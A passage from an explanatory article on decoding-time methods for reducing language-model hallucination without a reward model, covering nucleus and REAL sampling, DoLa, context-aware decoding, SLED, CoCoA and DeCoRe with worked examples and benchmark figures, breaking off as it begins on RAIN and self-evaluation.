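# Reducing hallucination and untrustworthy output during decoding without a trained reward model

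## How a model's text is chosen, and what a reward model adds

A large language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to produce text one token at a time. It runs with every request, after training has ended, so anyone who operates the model can change the decoding rule without retraining it.

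Hallucination is fluent text that is false or that a supplied source does not support. Trying to reduce it during decoding takes relatively few resources. One established method steers decoding with a reward model, a second model that developers train, usually on human preferences, to score answers. Good reward models are expensive to build, so researchers are increasingly trying to steer decoding with signals from the language model itself, such as its probabilities, the activity of its inner layers, or its replies when asked to check a draft.

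### From scores to a word

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" and has begun its reply with "The capital of Kazakhstan is". The correct answer is Astana, but the model's training text will also name Almaty and Nur-Sultan as the capital. Almaty, the largest city, was the capital until 1997, and Astana was called Nur-Sultan between 2019 and 2022. For simplicity, assume that each city name is a single token and that only four names can come next. The numbers that follow are invented.

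The model's last layer computes a raw score for each candidate token, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
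|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almaty | 3.0 | 43% | 55% | 35% |
| Astana | 2.8 | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| Nur-Sultan | 2.0 | 16% | 7% | 21% |
| Bishkek | 1.0 | 6% | 1% | 13% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model answers "Almaty" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it gives the right answer, "Astana", about one time in three. Changing the temperature alone cannot make "Astana" the most probable token, because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order.

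Two common rules remove unlikely candidates before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, then rescales those probabilities. With $p = 0.75$, the set is Almaty and Astana, which together hold 78% of the probability, or 55% and 45% after rescaling. With $p = 0.4$, the set contains only Almaty, so nucleus sampling becomes greedy decoding. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), attributes the appeal of nucleus sampling to its flexibility, since the set grows where the distribution is flat and shrinks where it is peaked, while a fixed $k$ keeps too few tokens in the first case and too many in the second.

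Greedy decoding is still the usual baseline in experiments, although it only picks the most probable token at each step. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, so a less probable first word can lead to a more probable sentence. Early tokens also influence later ones, so once the reply contains "Almaty", the model will probably continue with a fluent sentence about the wrong city.

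### False, unsupported and unsafe

The answer "Almaty" fails on factuality, which is whether an answer agrees with the world. Faithfulness is whether it agrees with a supplied document, even if the document is wrong. If the user pastes in a travel article from 2020 that lists Nur-Sultan as the capital, the answer "Nur-Sultan" is faithful but uses an outdated name. "Astana" is factual, but it would count as a hallucination in a summary of the article because the article doesn't support it.

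*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, makes the same point with the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying the name correctly answers a user who asks what the passage says, but not one who asks who holds the office today. A decoding rule that makes a model rely more on its documents can therefore improve faithfulness and reduce factuality on the same question.

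Some output is objectionable even though it is true. Suppose a user asks for the home address of a clerk at Astana's city hall, and the model reproduces it correctly from a leaked file in its training data. The model should not have given out the address, but checking facts against an encyclopedia would not catch the problem. The term "untrustworthy output" covers this case, along with text that endorses stereotypes or is unsafe in some other way.

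### What a reward model adds

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Its training data usually consist of pairs of answers to one prompt, with a person's mark on the better of the two. In the standard formulation, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big)}$$

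If one answer scores two points higher than another, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer it. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. It therefore learns what people prefer, which matches the truth only as far as the people who compared the answers knew or checked the facts. If they preferred a confident paragraph about Almaty to a curt "Astana", the reward model will give the paragraph a higher score.

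Developers often use such scores to train the language model further by reinforcement learning. The scores can also guide decoding without changing the language model. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they are correct, and requires N generations for each answer returned. In the example, at temperature 1, at least one of four draws is "Astana" with probability $1 - 0.65^4$, or about 82%, and at least one of eight with probability 97%. With four draws, a scorer that always ranks the right answer highest would therefore raise accuracy from 35% to 82%, while one that always ranks "Almaty" highest would raise the frequency of that error from 43% to 89%.

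A reward model can also guide the choice of each token. The decoder adds a weighted reward to each candidate's logit before applying softmax. A weighted reward of 1 for Astana alone raises its logit from 2.8 to 3.8 and its probability from 35% to 60%. This is harder to do well, because a reward model trained on complete answers must score partial ones.

One objection to training a reward model is that people must compare thousands of answers, and for factual questions they must look things up. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a close relative of the reward model, a classifier that learns from human labels whether each token is factual. Annotators need a very long time to check open-ended text, so the labelled set is small and often covers only a few subjects and the output of one language model. The classifier may therefore fail on other subjects,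 languages or models. A reward model has similar gaps on subjects where it had few comparisons to learn from, which can include privacy and social bias. It is also commonly a large model itself, and it has to run alongside the language model.

Without a reward model, best-of-N still needs a score to rank its candidates. If it ranks the four city names by the language model's own probabilities, "Almaty" ranks first again, and the extra sampling only reproduces greedy decoding. A useful substitute must use another signal that ranks "Astana" first, such as the model's evaluation of its own answers. The usefulness of such self-evaluation depends largely on whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones (discrimination) and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration).

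### How free is "reward-model-free"?

A "reward-model-free" method does not train a reward model, but it may involve other kinds of training. Huang sorts methods into four grades by the preparation they need before use. T0 methods use existing components directly. T1 methods estimate statistics or a threshold from calibration examples, without fitting a predictor of their own. T2 methods train an auxiliary part, such as a probe that reads the model's internal states. T3 methods update the language model itself.

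The core of Huang's review is limited to T0 and T1 and contains 44 studies, 32 of them T0 and 12 T1. Calibration is more common among methods that edit internal states (six of 16) than among those that rescore tokens (four of 15). Under this scheme, choosing a setting on labelled held-out examples counts as calibration, even if the finished rule has no learned parameters. That is stricter than everyday usage, but sensible, because anyone repeating the result on a new model may need fresh labelled data to find the setting again.

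REAL sampling is a borderline case. It needs no reward model or human labels, but Chang and colleagues train a 70-million-parameter forecaster for it, which would make it T2 by Huang's definitions. The forecaster uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the candidates, to adjust the nucleus threshold at every step. High entropy is harmless at the start of a sentence, where many words would fit, but it is a warning sign when the model has to name the capital of Kazakhstan, where only one answer is correct. The probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two situations because both distributions are flat.

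To separate them, Chang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes with the same training text. Larger models in the family tend to have lower entropy. The forecaster learns, from ten million lines of Wikipedia and web text, to predict how the entropy at a given point falls as models grow, and extends the curve to a model of infinite size. The limit is an estimate of the uncertainty that belongs to the text itself. Whatever the real model has beyond that, the residual entropy $R$, counts as a hazard, and the threshold becomes

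$$p = \exp(-R/T)$$

where $T$ is now a setting that trades factuality against variety, separate from the softmax temperature. If the forecaster puts the entropy of the city-name distribution at 1.2 and its limit at 0.2, then $R = 1$, and with $T = 1$ the threshold drops to 0.37.

In the example, only Almaty, the wrong answer, survives the cut. REAL sampling removes unlikely candidates but never reorders the likely ones. Chang and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast excludes every false candidate at $T = 1$, but the proof assumes that the top tokens are factual. The method therefore protects against sampling errors from the tail of the distribution but doesn't help when the model's first choice is wrong.

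On FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that checks a model's continuations against Wikipedia, REAL sampling with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model produced more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling at equal diversity. The same forecaster also helped two models from outside the Pythia family. Human raters compared continuations of 100 prompts. On factuality, they preferred REAL sampling in 26% of cases and nucleus sampling in 20.5%, with ties in the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant. On overall quality, they preferred REAL sampling in 29.5% of cases and nucleus sampling in 17%, which was a significant difference. Running the forecaster at every step made decoding about 11% slower.

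### What the operator has to see

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need only its text, because they compare several answers or ask the model to examine a draft. Others need token probabilities. The most demanding methods read or alter internal states, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has access to all three. Customers of a commercial model can use fewer of these methods because they work through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's computers.

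Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, documents replies that contain text and other content but no field for token probabilities or internal states. Developers are also losing control of basic decoding settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. For the preceding model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature, which rules out greedy decoding.

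Many recent models write working text, called reasoning, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to a model since superseded, users can set temperature and top-p or get token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", and requests that combine them with any other reasoning setting return an error. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that the Gemini API on Google's Vertex AI platform would return the probabilities of each chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer has since complained on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models return no such probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. This is one user's report, and Google may have changed the service since.

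Reading a model's token probabilities gives a developer less power than controlling them. With a list of the top alternatives, a developer can score an answer after the model has written it. But a rule that rescores the candidates at each step has to act before the next token is fixed, which in practice means the developer must run the model themselves. Methods that compare finished answers can be used much more widely, because a model with its temperature fixed at 1.0 can still produce varied samples.

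### Marking the answers

Many of the experiments on decoding use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions built around common misconceptions. In its open-ended form, an answer is marked truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it tells the user something relevant to the question. If the question asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, "Astana" earns both marks, "Almaty" is informative but untruthful, and "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. A model that declined every question would be truthful every time, so researchers also report the share of answers that earn both marks. As Huang notes, truthfulness and informativeness can change independently, and a gain in the combined share may come from fewer refusals with no gain in truthfulness.

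Measurements of current models run into the same difficulty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, presented a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models work without search tools, under an instruction to answer only when confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

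$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the full answer, not how often a user will meet a false statement. In November 2025, the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each answered 39% of the questions correctly and had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively.

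In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of responses not fully correct that were wrong, which for this model is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can reach a rate that low while answering very few questions correctly, provided it declines to answer most of the others. The new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those of 2025.

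## Contrasting two predictions from one model: DoLa and context-aware decoding

Nucleus sampling and REAL sampling remove unlikely tokens without reordering the rest, so neither can move "Astana" above "Almaty". A contrastive rule can, because it compares a preferred prediction for the next token with a reference prediction that lacks some of the relevant knowledge. It favors tokens that are more probable in the preferred prediction than in the reference. Both predictions can come from the same model. DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") compares predictions from the model's last layer and an earlier one. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a supplied document.

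### The contrastive score

Huang gives a common formula for the many versions of this idea. Each candidate token $w$ receives the score

$$s(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w)$$

where $p_+$ is its probability in the preferred prediction, $p_-$ is its probability in the reference, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. When both weights are 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio $p_+/p_-$. A token that is equally probable in both predictions then scores zero, however probable it is.

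Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced this log-ratio to make text fluent and keep it on topic, with no particular concern for truth. They contrasted two models from one family, a large one with 13 billion parameters and a small one with 125 million. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting the small model's prediction suppresses those habits. (SelfRW, a method for ranking finished answers, takes the log-ratio between two pruned copies of one model.)

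A new set of invented probabilities for the question about Kazakhstan's capital illustrates a serious weakness of the log-ratio. The preferred prediction comes from the last layer and the reference from an early layer. Other tokens share the remaining probability.

| Next token | Last layer | Early layer | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almaty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Astana | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.39 |
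| Bishkek | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 3.00 |

Scoring tokens by the log-ratio alone selects Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, because its probability grew twentyfold between the layers, though only to 2%. Ratios between very small probabilities are erratic, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, so some of them will usually have a large ratio by chance. In a real case found by Li and colleagues, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" scored higher than any sensible continuation because the large model gave it a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model $8 \times 10^{-14}$.

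The remedy is to exclude implausible tokens before computing the score. A token stays in the running only if

$$p_+(w) \geq c \cdot \max_v p_+(v)$$

and Li and colleagues set $c$ to 0.1. In the example, the cutoff is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05. Bishkek falls below it, and Astana wins. If the decoder samples from the two remaining cities, softmax turns their log-ratios back into ratios of 4 to 1, so Astana gets 80% and Almaty 20%. The last layer's own preference for Almaty has no further effect once both cities have passed the cutoff.

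The plausibility limit also keeps the correct token when it is easy to predict. After the first piece of the word "unicorn", both the large and the small model gave the second piece a probability of about 99%. Its log-ratio was therefore almost zero, lower than that of many bad continuations. But the other tokens share only 1% of the probability, and the cutoff is 9.9%, so only the correct piece remains.

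The rule can still choose a plausible but false token. If the early layer had given Astana 0.4 and Almaty 0.1, and the last layer's probabilities were unchanged from the table, the rule would have chosen Almaty by a wider margin than greedy decoding does. The contrast corrects an error only when the reference has the same error and lacks the information needed to correct it, so the case for each contrastive method depends on its choice of reference.

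### How DoLa chooses a layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models. Normally only the last layer's output goes to the vocabulary head, which converts an internal state into a logit for every token. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same head to earlier layers as well, which gives a next-token prediction from each. This works without extra training because the state changes gradually from layer to layer.

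DoLa's opening example is much like the one about Kazakhstan. When a model has to name the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is probable at every layer, presumably because it is the kind of word that fits there. The correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers. Subtracting a lower layer's prediction cancels the constant preference for "Seattle" and leaves the increase for "Olympia".

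Earlier studies gave reason to expect that facts affect a model's prediction mainly in its later layers. They had found grammatical information, such as parts of speech, in early layers and more information about meaning in later ones. Another study had located "knowledge neurons" in the top layers of BERT, an older language model. Chuang and colleagues then examined LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The prediction hardly changed after the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question, but it was still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986".

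DoLa uses this pattern to choose a reference layer for each token. It compares the last layer's prediction with each candidate layer's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The candidate with the largest divergence becomes the reference. DoLa then applies the log-ratio with equal weights and the plausibility limit set to 0.1. Decoding takes 1% to 8% longer.

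The choice is only partly automatic, because Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four groups and use labelled validation data to decide which group supplies the candidates. Huang therefore counts DoLa among the methods that need calibration. For TruthfulQA, validation selected the highest group at all four model sizes. For FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the true continuation of a passage from four options, it selected the lowest group, as it did for tasks with multi-step reasoning. *DoLa* explains the difference by saying that short answers consist mostly of factual words, while longer passages include many words that need no contrast with the higher layers. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. The need to select a group also makes the method harder to apply to a new task without labelled examples.

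The selection rule matters, since choosing a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. But *SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) found that with LLaMA-2-7B, a successor model, DoLa did worse when all 32 layers were candidates than when only the lower half were. This suggests the rule has limits, because more candidates should not hurt a rule that reliably selects the best reference layer.

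### More truth or fewer refusals

On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in the four LLaMA models. A version of GPT-3 trained to judge answers did the grading. The percentages below compare ordinary decoding with DoLa.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
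| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

LLaMA-7B's answers became more truthful, and refusals can explain little of the change because the model rarely declined to answer under either decoding rule. The share of answers that were informative but false (the informative share minus the share that were both informative and true) fell from 69.4% to 57.5%.

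The largest gain in the joint score, 17.4 points for LLaMA-33B, came with a fall in truthfulness. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa "consistently enhances truthful scores", but their own figures for this model contradict that. Subtracting the joint score from the other two columns shows where its answers went:

| LLaMA-33B, share of all answers | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
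| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| Informative but false | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| Neither | 0.2% | 0.3% |

DoLa mostly made this model answer questions it had declined under ordinary decoding. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 17 more true and useful answers and 6 more false ones. Someone who wants a model to decline rather than answer falsely would prefer ordinary decoding here, while someone who can check the answers might prefer DoLa. The joint score favors DoLa because refusals and false answers both score zero.

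There is some evidence of better answers even in this model. Among informative answers, the share that were true rose from 46% to 53% with DoLa. However, this doesn't establish that DoLa corrected mistakes, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions, and those the model had previously declined may have been easier or harder than the rest. DoLa improved some individual answers and worsened others. Asked when the US Declaration of Independence was signed, LLaMA-33B wrongly answered July 4, 1776 under ordinary decoding but correctly answered August 2 with DoLa. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

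The older contrast between two models had the opposite effect on LLaMA-33B. With LLaMA-7B as the reference, truthfulness rose to 81.5%, but the model answered "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions, and the joint score reached only 36.7%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following the prompt, which offered this reply as an option. The contrast would then have amplified instruction-following along with knowledge. This method scores far above DoLa on truthfulness but well below it on the joint score, so neither number is enough to decide whether a decoding rule has made a model more truthful.

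DoLa also cannot correct errors that the model learned in training. If every layer has learned that Almaty is still the capital, the probability of "Astana" does not grow across the layers, so DoLa has no increase to amplify.

### Other ways to use the layers

SLED, which stands for "self logits evolution decoding", avoids choosing one reference layer. It compares every earlier layer with the last one and estimates which token would best explain the change in logits between them if that token were the correct answer. It averages these estimates, giving more weight to layers where the match is closer, and moves the final logits part of the way toward the result. For token $i$, with final logit $z_i$, final probability $p_i$ and averaged estimate $m_i$, the new logit is

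$$z_i' = z_i - \frac{\alpha}{T}(p_i - m_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the last layer gives Almaty 0.5 and Astana 0.4, while the averaged estimate gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With $\alpha$ and $T$ both at 1, Almaty's logit falls by 0.3 and Astana's rises by 0.3, which is enough to reverse their order. Because $p_i$ and $m_i$ both lie between 0 and 1, the correction stays small, and a tiny probability in one layer can't produce a huge score as it can with a log-ratio. SLED still restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, mainly to save computation.

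With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model, SLED raised the joint TruthfulQA score from 23.3% to 33.3% and truthfulness from 31.2% to 38.3%. DoLa reached a joint score of 30.1% in the same test. DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences in long answers, so its developers added a repetition penalty. When Zhang and colleagues tested DoLa without the penalty on grade-school math problems, it lowered the model's accuracy from 28.7% to 18.9%, while SLED raised it slightly. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they show that the penalty is important to DoLa on long answers.

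Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, reported later tests with newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. On two difficult datasets, SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% compared with the original model and with DoLa. It ran about 4% slower than DoLa.

CoCoA, or "confusion and consistency aware" decoding, treats differences between layers as a warning sign. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, start from research that places the processing of facts in a model's middle layers. They expect a correctly recalled fact to have a stable representation there and a hallucination to have an unstable one. Where several next tokens are plausible, the decoder writes a short continuation for each and scores each continuation $S$ by

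$$\log p(S)\,\big(1 + \alpha D(S)\big)$$

Here $D(S)$ is the average change in the continuation's internal representation from one layer to the next across the middle third of the layers. Log-probabilities are negative, so a larger $D$ lowers the score. With $\alpha = 1$, a continuation with a log-probability of −2.0 and a $D$ of 0.3 scores −2.6. A continuation with a log-probability of −2.2 but a $D$ of 0.1 scores higher, at −2.42.

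With an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters, this raised the joint TruthfulQA score from 37.8% to 50.2%. When Subbalakshmi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the layer signal and leaves only the comparison of continuations, the joint score still rose to 42.2%. Truthfulness rose by more than 10 points without the layer signal, compared with 14 points for the full method, although the model also declined to answer more often. These joint scores are not comparable with the lower ones in *DoLa*, because they multiply the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative answers, whereas *DoLa* counts the answers that were both.

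On Qwen-2.5-14B, CoCoA lowered the joint score from 42.7% to 40.2%, and DoLa lowered it much more, to 27.5%. DoLa raised truthfulness from 69% to 83%, but only because refusals rose from 22.5% to 54.5%. On LLaMA-33B it had the opposite effect, making the model refuse less often.

DoLa and CoCoA also interpret changes between layers differently. DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises toward the last layer, while CoCoA penalizes continuations whose representation changes too much in the middle layers. Both could be right, since they measure different quantities at different depths. But a growing probability can reflect a fact, an instruction or an increasingly confident mistake, as Huang points out, and the layers contain no separate signal for truth.

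### With and without the document

Context-aware decoding addresses a different failure: a model may repeat what it learned in training even when a supplied document contains the correct answer. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many the country had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct when its training data were written.

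To counter this, the decoder runs the model twice at every step, with the document and without it. If $c$ is the document, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, the probability of the next token $y_t$ becomes

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $z$ is the logit. In the common score, this corresponds to weights of $a = 1+\alpha$ and $b = \alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores ordinary decoding, and a document that doesn't change the prediction has no effect at any setting. Shi and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions on which the document contradicts the model's memory.

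The formula has no plausibility limit, but its larger weight on the preferred prediction gives some of the same protection against implausible tokens. When $\alpha$ is 1, the decoder ranks tokens by $p_+^2/p_-$. In the earlier table of cities, this gives 0.5 for Almaty, 1.6 for Astana and 0.4 for Bishkek, so Astana wins without any exclusion. The protection is incomplete, because Bishkek would have scored 4 and won if the reference had given it a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

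Shi and colleagues tested eight models from four families on summarizing news articles, and the method improved every one. For LLaMA-30B on one of the two news collections, an automatic score for how well the summary's facts agree with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The effect was larger when the document contradicted the model's memory. NQ-Swap is a set of questions with supporting documents in which researchers replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same kind, and a model's answer counts as correct if it repeats the replacement. LLaMA-30B answered 9.6% of the questions correctly with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On the unaltered documents, context-aware decoding raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%.

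The exception was FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model whose training had included the unaltered questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 85.5% to 82.5% in the larger of two versions, and by less in the smaller. When a model already uses the document well, the contrast can add little and may reduce accuracy. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) has since proposed a variant meant to prevent such drops, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) splits the contrast into separate factors.

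### When the document is wrong

NQ-Swap rewards a model for repeating a falsehood in the document it is given. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but a high score is not evidence of factuality. The danger is clearest in a case Huang describes, where a document contains a wrong date. When the decoder removes the document, the wrong date may be the token that loses the most probability, because the model would never have produced it from memory.

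Suppose a user asks when Almaty stopped being the capital, and the supplied article has transposed two digits, printing 1979 instead of 1997. With invented probabilities, and treating each year as one token:

| Year | With the article | Without it | Context-aware, α = 0.5 | Context-aware, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 60% | 98% | 21% | 4% |
| 1979 | 40% | 2% | 79% | 96% |

Greedy decoding gives the correct year because the model's memory outweighs the misprint. Context-aware decoding gives the wrong year at both settings. The method has worked as intended by making the answer faithful to the article, but the answer is now false. If the article had been right and the model's memory wrong, the same calculation would have corrected an error. The two predictions alone are not enough to determine which source is right.

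"1979" would be right in a summary of the article but wrong in an answer about history, so whoever deploys the rule must decide in advance whether to trust the documents more than the model. That decision is easier for a company's current price list than for pages from a web search. Huang recommends testing such methods separately with correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer.

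In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested context-aware decoding on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary decoding, it barely changed accuracy on unaltered documents, from 69.7% to 69.8%. On NQ-Swap, it increased how often the model repeated the false replacement from 60.6% to 74.2%. The model already used correct documents about as well as the method could make it, so almost the entire effect was to make the model agree more often with documents that contradicted its memory.

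DeCoRe compares a model's normal prediction with the one it makes when some of its attention heads are switched off. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and some, called retrieval heads, specialize in copying facts from the prompt. Gema and colleagues identify these by hiding a fact in a long text and recording which heads copy it. Switching off the most active retrieval heads makes the model more likely to hallucinate, so DeCoRe subtracts the resulting prediction from the normal one. The contrast's strength equals the entropy of the normal prediction at that step, so a confident prediction changes little.

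On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe raised the same Llama 3 model's score from 60.6% to 66.1%. Context-aware decoding raised it more, while DoLa left it near 61%. But unlike context-aware decoding, DeCoRe doesn't need a separate document to remove, so it also works when the model answers from memory or follows an instruction in the prompt.

### Adjusting the influence of the document

Relying strongly on a document also affects how a model writes. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports results for context-aware decoding in conversations where replies should draw on a supplied passage. The method made a LLaMA-2 chat model's replies match the passage more closely, raising one measure from 60.9 to 67.0. But coherence with the conversation fell from 57.3 to 52.8, and a score for using the passage without copying it fell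 from 30.0 to 21.7.

Their own method, collaborative decoding, adds the two predictions instead of subtracting one from the other. It gives the prediction made without the document more weight when that prediction is confident and agrees with the other, and less when the two conflict. It also favors tokens that are close to the document in meaning or that draw the model's attention to it. The replies matched the document as closely as those from context-aware decoding, while coherence stayed at 57.6 and the score for using the document without copying it stayed at 29.9. The model's memory, which context-aware decoding treats as a source of error, was useful for phrasing natural replies.

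*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the document and leaves the model's memory alone. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. Others increase the bonus when the document changes the model's prediction, or give a larger one to the tokens that seem most relevant. The paper compares these versions with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the strength of the contrast to the difference between the two predictions. The table shows accuracy for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

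| Rule | Document agrees with memory | Document contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Fixed bonus | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Bonus weighted by relevance | 73.4% | 32.4% |

A bonus makes the document's words more likely but doesn't make the remembered answer less likely, so it often fails to override an answer the model remembers strongly. Whether that is a defect again depends on whether the document is correct. The low scores on NQ-Swap show that the model often didn't repeat the false replacement, but they don't show how often it gave the true answer instead. No rule in the comparison did best in both columns, and AdaCAD, which followed contradictory documents most often, did worst when there was no contradiction.

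All these methods assume that either the document or the model's memory contains the answer. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) deals with the case where neither does. Its method, contrastive decoding with abstention, adds a third prediction from a prompt that tells the model to decline, and combines the logits from the three prompts:

$$z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\, z_a$$

The subscripts stand for the model's memory ($p$, for "parametric"), the document as context ($c$) and abstention ($a$). The weights for memory and the document depend on how confident the model is with each source compared with its confidence on prompts that contain no content. If memory has a weight of 0.1 and the document 0.2, the abstention prompt has the remaining 0.7, and the model will probably decline to answer.

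This gives the decoder an alternative to guessing, but it requires running the model several times for each token. It doesn't resolve the conflict over the misprinted year, because the weights measure confidence and, as Huang notes, can't establish that a source is true. An article that clearly prints "1979" may make the model confident enough to repeat it.

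## Asking the model to judge its draft and going back: RAIN

Contrastive rules adjust the probability of the next token without checking the text it leads to. Other methods, such as RAIN (rewindable auto-regressive inference), generate a little text, ask the same model whether it is acceptable, and use the reply to decide whether to keep it. RAIN explores several continuations, going back each time to try another, and keeps one that the model judges harmless.

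### Scoring each step of a solution

An earlier method came from research on reasoning. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) had models solve problems in steps, each a sentence or a line of a program, and scored every step before continuing so that an early mistake would not spoil the rest. In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, and the model must find their combined weight. A program that adds the 2 pounds instead of subtracting them returns 627 instead of 623, even if every other line is right.

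To score a step, the method shows it to the same model with a multiple-choice question about whether it is correct. The probability that the model gives to the option "correct" is the step's correctness score, $C$. A solution to problem $x$ with steps $s^1, s^2, \ldots$ then receives the total score

$$E = \prod_t P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}$$

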